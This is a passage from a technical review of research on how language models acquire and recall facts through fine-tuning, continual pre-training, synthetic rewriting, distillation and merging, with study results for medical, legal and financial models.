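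Models that have had normal pre-training can sometimes learn to retrieve facts after memorising them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise pairs of names, such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained it for one pass on ordinary questions about half of the pairs. Accuracy across a range of ordinary wordings rose from 36% to 76%. In a test with books and authors, training on questions about a single fact was enough for about the same accuracy.

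The model's original training had presumably taught it much about how people ask for facts, knowledge that a model trained only on biographies lacks. The pairs also put the two names next to each other, so there were no intervening details to learn from instead. But extensive pre-training isn't always necessary. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model from scratch on artificial facts that it could not retrieve in a new prompt format. After further training in that format on half of the subjects, the model could retrieve facts about the other half too.

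### Recognising an answer without recalling it

A model may recognise a correct answer that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, using ten wordings for each. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could give the answer, and the training loss didn't show when this gap opened or closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to give the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

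Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how much a model can say without the options. They can also miss incomplete updates. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. If belvarone's starting dose changed from 40 mg to 20 mg, such a model might answer "20 mg" when asked for the dose, but "yes" when asked whether it was 40 mg.

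The same gap can make SFT look more destructive than it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions whose answers included explanations. The model's accuracy on general trivia fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. They examined 300 questions that the model answered correctly before training but not after. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format for the scoring. Putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

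Some of the facts that seem forgotten in other SFT experiments may still be retrievable in a different wording. This is less likely when training and test use the same short questions, as in the experiments that taught Google's PaLM 2 facts it didn't know.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding Wikipedia text to the training lowered the score on the full trivia test from 44.0% after ordinary SFT to 32.9%. Training the model to match its original predictions on the same text gave a score of 51.6%. This fits the earlier finding that penalizing a model for departing from its previous predictions can protect old facts.

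### Unrecalled facts in stronger models

Much larger models also store facts that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the page up to where the fact appears. It counted as recalled if the model correctly answered four questions without that text: two wordings in the original direction and two in reverse.

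By these definitions, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without writing out their reasoning. The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A model that can answer in only one direction counts as failing. A page's opening text can also help a model guess the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

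Recall was much worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when the questions were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Alternatively, the options may let a model avoid the reverse direction. If the question is which band played its first gig at a certain club, and Oasis is an option, the model can recall where Oasis first played.

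Wording, by contrast, had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. This is an important limit on Jang's findings, which come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and invented facts one sentence long. Even among those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on "- Capital of X:" without any practice. A strong model's training has probably included enough ways of asking a question that the colon format no longer matters. But Calderon's facts came from the models' original training, which may have included each fact in many wordings. The results don't show how well the same models would retrieve a fact they had just learned from one document.

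Smaller models also appear to store knowledge that they do not express in their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained classifiers to recognise correct answers from the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the classifiers were 40% better in relative terms than the models' output probabilities at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifiers' advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so it is hard to say how much hidden knowledge a typical model has.

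Written reasoning can recover many of these facts. In Calderon's tests, it let models designed for reasoning recall 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed without it, but no more than 20% of facts they hadn't stored. Each question needed only one fact, so the reasoning probably helped the models find answers they had already stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, use reasoning to retrieve facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. RING's gains from practising retrieval also suggest that training can improve access to stored facts.

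Reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model makes up facts while recalling an answer, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Choosing responses whose intermediate facts were all correct improved accuracy.

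## The same fact taught by repetition or by varied examples

If a model can retrieve a fact only in wordings it was trained on, training it on many versions of the fact may help. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching invented facts to Qwen3 models. They trained one group of models on a single sentence repeated many times, and the other on 24 different examples of the same fact.

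### Five questions about a metal

One of the facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the repeated version, the model trained on this statement in two fixed formats. The varied version mixed rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios that follow from the fact, and contrasts with ordinary metals. O'Neill and colleagues then asked five types of question that were not in the training data:

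| Type | Question | Answer required by strict marking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine's state change with temperature? | It turns liquid when colder than −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do once it is colder than −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine container holding liquid nitrogen stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
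| Counterfactual | How does Zorvathine react to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

Lenient marking also accepts an answer that states the fact without answering the question. If the model responds to the nitrogen question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes lenient marking but fails strict marking, because it hasn't worked out what happens to the container. Lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy therefore measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

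After a model had learned one fact, this gap was 26–28 points when the fact was taught by repetition and 3–4 points when it was taught by varied examples. Results were similar for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, and for the 4-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning.

Repeating the statement for 192 updates instead of 24 brought no consistent improvement on the last three types of question, so the problem wasn't simply too little training. Training on 24 rewordings and direct questions, with no worked consequences, still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The model could therefore learn to apply the fact without examples of its use.

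Dilution is an unlikely cause of the failure with repetition, because almost every word in the Zorvathine sentence carries part of the fact. The SFT loss function can't be the cause either, since both versions computed loss only on the answer tokens; they differed in their text. The varied examples don't fit neatly under continual pre-training or SFT, because they combine document-like restatements with question-answer pairs and stated consequences.

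### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues next taught the 4-billion-parameter model 20 facts one at a time, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. They then asked it about the first 19 facts, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Under strict marking, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when taught by repetition and 46% when taught with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

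Variety might make each fact more durable, or it might make later training less harmful. To find out which, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the two stages separately. These are the scores on the first fact, averaged over 24 choices of that fact:

| First fact | Ten later facts repeated (%) | Ten later facts varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

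Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points, while varying the examples for the first fact had no clear effect. If a hospital trains a model on new drug labels every month, the model could therefore forget last month's labels because of how the hospital wrote this month's examples.

This may be because repeated updates on one sentence move the weights further than the same number of updates on different examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the size of the weight change. They tried to make successive LoRA updates overlap less, but accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

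Varied examples also made the model worse at answering general questions. After training on 20 facts this way, its accuracy on 100 general questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%, a large drop for learning only 20 sentences.

### Traces of forgotten facts

After training on the 20 repeated facts, the model often failed every question about an earlier one. In 54 such cases across three runs, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of a sentence stating the forgotten fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase from learning the fact remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 (69%) contained material from a fact the model had learned later. They suggest that later training made the old facts harder to access without erasing them.

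This is plausible, but a sentence that keeps 69% of its increase in log-probability can still be much less likely than it was just after training. Suppose learning a fact raises the log-probability of its sentence from −40 to −2. If 69% of the increase remains, the log-probability is about −14, and the sentence is more than 100,000 times less likely than it was just after training. Some of the remaining increase may also come from training on the later facts, which taught the model to produce statements in the same formats.

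### Learning from a copy that can see the fact

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher that has the fact in its prompt. After 20 facts, the student scored 13% when the teacher had written the practice answers. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token, it scored 27% or 31%, depending on the loss used to compare the two models. All three scores were well below the 46% for SFT with the same varied prompts.

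Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, found the opposite. They used about 200 documents from each of four sources: Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Llama-3-8B wrote questions about each document and answered them with the document in its prompt. A copy of the model then learned to match the original's probabilities without seeing the document. The loss, averaged over the N tokens of an answer, was

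L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(p_teacher(· | document, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁))

The two models start out identical, so at first their predictions differ only where the document changes them. In an answer about belvarone's dose, their predictions would differ on "10" but match on "mg". The training signal therefore falls mainly on the tokens that carry new information, without anyone having to select them. Self-distillation thus partly addresses both dilution and the narrowness of SFT.

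Averaged over the four sources, the distilled model scored 88.4%, compared with 80.7% for SFT on the same questions and 89.2% for RAG. Next-token training on the documents gave only 31–63%, depending on the source. Distillation also caused less forgetting than SFT. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original model averaged 38.3%, the distilled model 34.0% and the SFT model 31.9%. When the distilled model was also trained to keep matching the original model on ordinary instructions, its score rose to 37.2%.

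Distillation probably teaches a fact only as well as the teacher can use it, which may explain why it did so much worse for O'Neill. In that experiment, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the answers for SFT, while distillation depended on a small teacher that may have reasoned badly about a metal that melts when cooled. By the twentieth fact, that teacher had also been through 19 earlier updates. Kujanpää's teacher never changed, and the student learned all the documents from one source together.

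### Rewriting a whole collection

Writing 24 examples by hand for every fact in a folder of documents would be impractical, but a language model can do it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced the idea of having a model expand a small collection into a much larger one and then running ordinary CPT on the result. Their program, EntiGraph, works in two steps:

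1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the important people, places and concepts in a document.
2. It takes pairs and groups of three from the list and writes about how they are related in that document.

For the belvarone label, one text might discuss kidney impairment and the maximum dose, and another might discuss belvarone, CYP3A4 and drug levels in the blood.

Yang and colleagues turned 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens in total, into 455 million tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B on these and tested it on 4,609 four-option questions:

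| Version of the model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| CPT on EntiGraph text | 56.2 |
| No further training, with RAG | 60.4 |
| CPT on EntiGraph text, with RAG | 62.6 |

CPT on the original documents made the model worse. CPT on EntiGraph text gave about 80% of the improvement from RAG, even though it still weighted every token equally. Changing the text can therefore make CPT work without changing the token weights, though the weights may still matter. Simple paraphrases helped less as their number grew, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

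The researchers explain the gains with a model of facts as links between concepts. If a document links A to B and B to C, the generated text can also link A directly to C. In their theory, accuracy after t generated texts is roughly

accuracy ≈ p + C (1 − Σₖ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links stated in the original documents, and C is the further share that can be derived from them. Rewriting the documents can add only these derivable links. Each new text adds a given derivable link with probability aₖ, and μₖ is the share of derivable links with that probability. After 1,000 texts, a link with a 1-in-1,000 chance per text has a 63% chance of having appeared, while one with a 1-in-100,000 chance per text has a 1% chance. Links with a higher chance therefore appear early, and later texts add fewer new ones.

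The theory assumes that the trained model only memorises links and never combines them itself. GPT-4 Turbo combines them when it writes the text. EntiGraph therefore addresses the complaint about unconnected knowledge by adding connections to the documents, which is useful because small models were bad at chaining biomedical facts. But EntiGraph works on one document at a time, so nothing prompts it to write about belvarone and clarithromycin together if they appear on different labels.

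### Different kinds of text work together

How much variety a model needs seems to depend on the questions. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven prompts to rewrite documents in forms such as lists of key concepts, case studies, discussions and teacher-style explanations. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 200 short Wikipedia passages this way and was then trained on the results. It answered 91.3% of questions correctly without the passages, while the untrained model answered 91.4% correctly with them. Training on plain paraphrases instead gave 86.9%. But the answers to these questions are phrases from the passages. On Yang's harder questions about long documents, Llama 3 8B scored only 57.0% with the seven prompts, less than a point above its score with EntiGraph.

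*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did better on the same collection of long documents by combining generated documents with generated question-answer pairs. Accuracy levelled off below that of RAG when the model was trained on either type alone. With an equal mixture, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% at 700 million tokens and was still improving, compared with 65.3% for the original model with RAG. Telling the generator to focus each document on a particular question raised accuracy to 68.2%.

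The mixture suggests that the two kinds of text teach partly different things. Question-answer pairs about medical records made generated documents about fictional stories more useful, even though the pairs contained no facts from the stories, presumably because they taught the model how to retrieve what it had learned. Pairs about the stories themselves worked even better, so they also added knowledge. The answers had to include an explanation, because training on short answers alone gave poor accuracy.

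### Adding a textbook's outline

A textbook's table of contents shows how the parts of a subject fit together, but ordinary CPT cuts the book into pieces and ignores their order. *Structure-aware Domain Knowledge Injection for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces StructTuning, a method meant to restore these connections. One model gives each piece of text a title, and another arranges the titles into an outline. CPT then trains on each piece with its place in the outline written before it, and the outline is excluded from the loss. The model is also trained to reproduce the whole outline. In the SFT stage, Llama3-70B adds explanations to the practice answers and writes new questions, some of which need information from several parts of the outline.

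Liu and colleagues report that StructTuning matches standard knowledge injection with 5% of the data. On medical exam questions in six languages, Llama3-8B averaged 62.8% without medical continual pre-training, 67.75% after standard training on 25.5 billion tokens, and 67.74% after StructTuning on 1.2 billion. StructTuning took three days instead of more than 30 on eight GPUs.

The outline probably wasn't the main reason. The researchers added the parts of StructTuning one by one to Llama2-7B, using English textbooks and 1,273 English questions:

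| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5 |
| Ordinary CPT, then SFT | 46.3 |
| CPT with the outline, then SFT | 46.5 |
| CPT with the outline, then SFT with structured explanations | 50.0 |

Adding the outline to CPT gained 0.2 points, or about three questions, while the structured explanations gained 3.5 points. No run combined ordinary CPT with the richer answers, so the outline may have been unnecessary in the first stage. Still, the result supports the complaint that bare question-answer pairs teach too little, since the model learned more from the same questions when their answers included explanations. The outline looked more useful on a separate test of remembering passages, where it raised the share of answer words recalled from 24.2% to 26.7%, and structured explanations raised it to 31.5%.

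The 5% figure also depends on which data the researchers kept. They selected the longest documents first, including textbooks, so some of the saving may come from better material. Including the outline's tokens in the loss lowered English accuracy by only 0.1 points in a version with extra questions, so token weighting seems to have had little effect.

### Textbook chapters, blogs and forum answers

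Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested new wording separately from new ways of explaining the same material. They chose 36 documents published after OLMo-2's training data was collected: computer science papers, US appeals court opinions and medical case reports. AI models paraphrased the documents and also rewrote them as textbook chapters, blog posts and forum-style questions and answers, which the researchers call auxiliary views. Every training set had the same number of tokens about the documents, so sets with auxiliary views had fewer copies of the originals.

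In one test, the researchers resumed OLMo-2 7B's original pre-training and mixed in the new text for 100 updates. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and about conclusions that follow from them:

| Text about the documents | Stated facts (%) | Inferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
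| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Paraphrases barely helped here, while auxiliary views improved both recall and inference. CPT can therefore teach a model knowledge it can use, if the documents explain the material in several ways.

Dilution also does not easily explain the results. The exact phrases that answered the factual questions appeared 0.39 times per 1,000 tokens in the originals but only 0.11 times in the auxiliary views, yet models still learned more from the views. The views may have expressed some of the facts in other words, though. The model trained only on the views was worse at completing sentences with those exact phrases, so the originals are worth keeping in the training set when a model needs to quote a statute or a dose exactly.

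The benefit of paraphrases was small in a 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Paraphrases helped mainly when each update used a small batch of text. With small batches, training on the originals alone began to make the model worse after about 20 exposures, and paraphrases delayed this. Large batches contained more unrelated text, which gave similar protection.

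Lee and colleagues also tested material from outside the documents. Contextual knowledge came from the papers and court opinions that a document cites. Prerequisite knowledge came from generated textbook chapters on the basics that the document takes for granted. For belvarone, a clinical trial cited on the label would be contextual, and a chapter on how the kidneys clear drugs would be prerequisite. The table shows how much each increased the log-probability of the correct answer for the papers and opinions:

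| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, smaller token budget | 4.23 | 2.03 |
| Paraphrases, full budget | 7.35 | 3.95 |
| Paraphrases and contextual knowledge, full budget | 6.87 | 3.88 |
| Paraphrases and prerequisite knowledge, full budget | 6.68 | 3.97 |

The differences were small: contextual knowledge was better for facts, making the correct answer about 20% more probable, and prerequisite knowledge was better for inferences, making it about 9% more probable. The advantage for facts may be partly because cited works contained the exact answers about twice as often. Neither kind consistently beat using the same number of tokens for paraphrases. Background reading therefore helps, but it doesn't replace text about the new material itself.

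### Documents in the form of instructions

Another method changes the format of the documents without generating new explanations. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) turns sentences into exercises for instruction-tuned models. An exercise might hide "below 25 °C" in the belvarone label's storage sentence for the model to fill in. In others, the model extracts subject–verb–object relations from a sentence, or writes a sentence from such relations. The aim is to prevent CPT from damaging the model's ability to follow instructions.

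The exercises beat plain next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons on news and scientific papers. Three of those wins came from one setting in which plain next-token training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 34.7 to 0.2. Each experiment ran once, on models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Exercises that hide meaningful phrases or work with relations beat exercises that hide random tokens in only 8 of 16 comparisons. They should do better than that if the main problem is that unimportant tokens take up too much of the training signal. The exercise format may protect a model from collapse, but these results are little evidence that choosing more meaningful tokens taught it more.

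### What the extra text costs

Generating the text can take more computing than training on it. For their largest run, Han and colleagues estimate about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly three-quarters of them for the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the 700 million tokens. They convert this to 18.5 hours on one H100 GPU, assuming it runs at its theoretical peak with no overhead, so the real time would be several times longer. Smaller models also need more text. From fitted curves, they estimate that to match RAG, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as many tokens as the original documents contain, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many.

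More efficient methods may need less generated data. *DKL* (2026) reports that decoupled knowledge learning lost only 2.24% of its performance when the number of generated question-answer pairs was cut to an eighth. A more elaborate generator isn't always better. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes the training text, began to produce repetitive text. It did well with small amounts of data, but at the largest scale it reached only 74.2% on the Wikipedia questions, below plain paraphrasing.

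The generator can also introduce errors. If it turns "do not exceed 10 mg" into "take 10 mg", CPT will train the model on the mistake as readily as on the label, possibly in hundreds of versions. To reduce this risk, EntiGraph keeps the source document in the prompt and Tang instructs the generator to stick to the text, but neither measure guarantees accuracy. Using a more knowledgeable generator may not help much. Of the 11 generator set-ups Lee and colleagues compared, the one with the least knowledge of the subjects, gpt-oss-20B, produced the most useful text. They caution that this may not hold in fields so specialised that the generator can't understand the documents.

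Having the text in the prompt usually still helps after this training. Han's trained models without RAG beat the original models with RAG in five of six model-dataset combinations, but adding RAG to the trained models raised their scores in all six, by 1.5 to 9.1 points. Tang's model came within 0.1 points of the untrained model with the passages in its prompt, but training it took about 4,000 times as much text as the passages contained.

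## Medical, legal and financial models trained in practice

Most of the experiments so far taught models a limited set of facts and then asked about them. Developers of a medical or financial model want competence across a whole field, and they may train on billions of tokens. In a collection that large, common facts already appear in many wordings, which should help the model learn them. CPT at this scale usually raises scores, but often by only a few points, and part of the improvement doesn't come from new knowledge.

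### Style before facts

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues measured how eight models changed during training on German medical text. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The text contained 9.5 billion tokens from 7.3 million web documents that a classifier had labelled as medical. Each model trained on it once, and the researchers saved 18 checkpoints along the way.

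They merged every checkpoint with the original model. Merging combines the weights of two models without any training. In its simplest form, each weight becomes

merged = (1 − t) × original + t × trained

so t = 0 gives the original model and t = 1 the trained one. Doll and colleagues used a variant called SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, with a different t for different layers. Their values average 0.5, so a merged model keeps roughly half of the change that CPT made.

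Merging was meant to restore skills that continual pre-training (CPT) had damaged, especially following instructions, and it mostly worked. Qwen3-4B's score on German school mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 57.9% after CPT and rose to 72.2% after merging. All eight merged models did at least as well as their originals on average across five general tests.

The researchers then tracked two kinds of improvement. They tested accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions in German, and they had GPT-5-mini compare each checkpoint's written answers to 216 medical prompts with the original model's answers. To compare the speed of the two, they fitted a curve to each:

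y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score flattens out, and τ sets the speed. A model reaches 90% of its total gain after τ ln 10 tokens, or about 2.3τ. These are the medians:

| Measure | Tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
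| Change in word use | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

The change in word use is measured by comparing how often each token appears in the checkpoint's answers and in the original model's, so it doesn't depend on a judge.

Written answers therefore stopped improving after about half the training that multiple-choice accuracy needed, though the evidence for this gap is only suggestive. Preferences levelled off before accuracy in five of the six models with usable fits for both measures (p = 0.06), and only two of them showed a clear difference individually.

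Scores for individual qualities of the answers fit the same account. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose early in training and then flattened, while factuality scores kept rising to the end. Doll and colleagues conclude that a model can sound like a medical expert before it has the knowledge of one, and that nobody should rely on a judge's preferences alone to decide whether it is ready.

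A simple explanation is that every medical document is an example of medical style, but only a few contain any given fact. The model would then learn facts later than style even without filler in the training data. All the runs weighted tokens equally, so they can't show whether weighting the facts more heavily would shorten the delay.

Results were less encouraging on HealthBench, a stricter test that scores health conversations against checklists written by doctors. Doll and colleagues used 180 of these conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals. Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B also improved. These two models also had the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions. The three larger Qwen3 models scored lower than their originals, though with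 so few conversations the small changes may be noise.

### German medical models against a larger general one

The same group had already used this collection to ask whether a small medical model could compete with a larger general one. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, July 2026), they trained three models on it for two passes and merged them with their originals. These are the average scores on four German medical tests:

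| Model | Original (%) | After CPT (%) | After merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The largest model gained the fewest points, but it also had the fewest errors left to correct. After merging, the three models made 13%, 15% and 11% fewer errors than they did originally, so the benefit was more even than it looks from the point gains.

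GPT-4.1-mini preferred the medical Qwen2.5-7B's written answers to those of the unmodified 24-billion-parameter model 31% of the time, up from 9% before training. But the merged 24-billion-parameter model's answers lost to the original's, even though its multiple-choice score had risen by three points. This is the reverse of a model that sounds expert before it has the knowledge. Doll and colleagues suspect that merging settings chosen for small models don't suit large ones.

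Training also had side effects that multiple-choice tests can't detect. Another judge, GPT-4.1, found that the original Mistral-7B switched between languages in 12 of 216 answers, and the merged version in 207. Qwen2.5-7B didn't have this problem, and the number of its answers with typing errors fell from 118 to 41. The judge found fewer hallucinations and contradictions in both 7-billion-parameter models after training, although a judge without a medical reference will miss some errors. The opposite happened when researchers fine-tuned models on question-answer pairs full of unknown facts.

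In the most informative run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a random sample of German web pages, only 0.89% of which were medical. The sample was as large as the medical collection. The model's average score rose from 59.1% to 61.7%, which is 45% of the gain from training on the medical collection. On the German version of MedQA, the model trained on the random sample scored slightly higher than the one trained on the medical collection, 53.2% to 52.6%.

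Nearly half of the apparent medical learning may therefore have been practice in German. Qwen had probably learned much of the medicine from English text and needed training to retrieve it in German, much as small models in the laboratory needed training on a new wording. A result for BioMistral, an older model trained further on mostly English biomedical papers, also suggests this, since it scored 43.6% on the German tests, below the ordinary Mistral-7B.

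### Training on a medical graph or searching it

Continual pre-training and retrieval are hard to compare when they use different sources. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) took the facts for both from UMLS, a US government collection of medical vocabularies. They turned it into a graph of 3.4 million concepts joined by 34.2 million relations.

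For CPT, they wrote the graph out as about 100 million words of definitions and short statements, such as "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus". For retrieval, a program found the part of the graph related to a question and put its relations in the prompt. They tested the results on two sets of biomedical questions:

| Model | Method | PubMedQA (%) | BioASQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
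| BERT | CPT | 50.7 → 53.0 | 66.6 → 71.6 |
| BioBERT | CPT | 52.8 → 54.2 | 79.7 → 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 51.2 → 54.4 | 75.0 → 80.0 |

BERT is an early general-purpose model that fills in masked words, and BioBERT is a version that had already trained on 4.5 billion words of biomedical text. Klila and colleagues attribute BioBERT's mixed results to diminishing returns. This could explain why the new text added little, but not why the BioASQ score fell. The model may have forgotten something, or the unnatural sentences in the new text may have made it worse. Facts diluted by filler are an unlikely cause, because nearly every word in those sentences belongs to a name, a definition or a relation.

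The comparison doesn't show that retrieval is better than continual pre-training, because only BERT and BioBERT had continual pre-training and only the far larger Llama had retrieval. BioASQ also has 140 test questions, so Llama's five-point gain amounts to only seven questions.

One of those answers shows how retrieval can lead to a correct answer for a bad reason. When asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama incorrectly answered no on its own and correctly answered yes with the graph. The retrieved path connected the drug and the disease only because both appear in CTRP Terminology, a list of terms for reporting clinical trials. Appearing on the same list is no evidence that a drug works. A reader can at least inspect the path and notice the problem, which isn't possible with an answer from the weights.

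### Training examples that fine-tuning fails to teach

Average scores after SFT can hide training examples that a model still gets wrong. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models until the loss levelled off, then tested them on the same examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

The researchers tested each example by having the model pick its answer from among several plausible wrong ones, usually five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model was right in less than 20% of attempts, so with five attempts, it was never right. The models had been trained to write the answers rather than choose among options, so some of these failures may reflect trouble using a learned answer in a new format. In the tests of commercial fine-tuning services, OpenAI's models could repeat nearly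 all the new facts they had trained on when asked the same questions as in training.

Xue and colleagues propose five causes and tried a treatment for each:

| Proposed cause | Treatment | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge the example depends on | CPT on relevant documents, then SFT again | 9.4–14.1% |
| The example contradicts the model's original training | CPT on verified sources | 1.6–2.8 points |
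| Training examples contradict each other | Keep them in separate batches | 2.5–2.9 points |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat what the model is losing | 1.2–1.5 points |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | Train longer, until validation results stop improving | 1.8–1.9 points |

The rows come from different tests, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable, but missing knowledge seems to matter most. Suppose the answer in an SFT example is that a patient on belvarone can't take clarithromycin. A model that has already learned that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 can connect the answer to that fact. Otherwise, it has to memorise an arbitrary pairing.

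To address this cause, Xue and colleagues extracted the facts behind the failed examples and kept those the original model almost never got right. For each unfamiliar entity, they gathered about 20 documents from Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model. These documents made up 20% of the CPT text, and the rest was general text. They then repeated SFT, and scores rose on all three subject tests: MedQA, LegalBench and FinanceBench. More passes of SFT alone helped only marginally.

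This is good evidence that repeating question-answer pairs doesn't supply missing background, but weaker evidence for CPT as a method, because the model also received new information. Teaching the same retrieved facts as extra question-answer pairs would show whether they had to be presented as plain text.

### Why the results differ so much

In Nie's comparison, by contrast, CPT barely raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the medical licensing questions and slightly lowered its bar-exam score. The amount of text partly explains the difference, since the German collection was about 550 times the size of Nie's medical textbooks. But more text doesn't help if it is irrelevant, as nearly all of the legal collection was. Xue's documents, chosen because the model lacked the facts in them, led to the largest gains in medicine and law.

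*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) compared three published CPT models, all built from Llama-3-8B, on 18 financial tasks. Llama-3-8B itself averaged 24.9% and the finance model 35.9%, a much larger gain than in German medicine. But Llama-3-8B had no instruction tuning, and the finance model had next-token training on documents with question-answer pairs added, so some of the 11-point gain probably reflects practice in answering questions rather than knowledge of finance. The model trained on mathematics scored 23.9%, below Llama-3-8B.

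Ueda and colleagues also merged these models, mainly by adding up their changes:

merged = original + Σ λᵢ (trainedᵢ − original)

where λᵢ sets how much of each model's change to keep. Merging the finance model with the original gave 36.5%, and adding the mathematics model raised this to 38.9%, even though the mathematics model was poor at the tasks on its own. Adding a third model, trained on Japanese, lowered the score to 37.8%, and with the two other merging methods the three-way versions did much worse. The researchers picked the settings that scored best on the same tasks, so differences of a point or less mean little.

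In one question, a model had to find a figure in a company's accounts and subtract it from a hypothetical figure for the following year. The finance model took the wrong figure from the table and the mathematics model wrote about something else, but the merged model got the right answer. On another question, the merged model gave the wrong percentage, though the mathematics model had calculated it correctly. The successful case combined two skills, reading a table and doing arithmetic, so it doesn't show that merging can connect a fact stored in one model with a fact stored in another.

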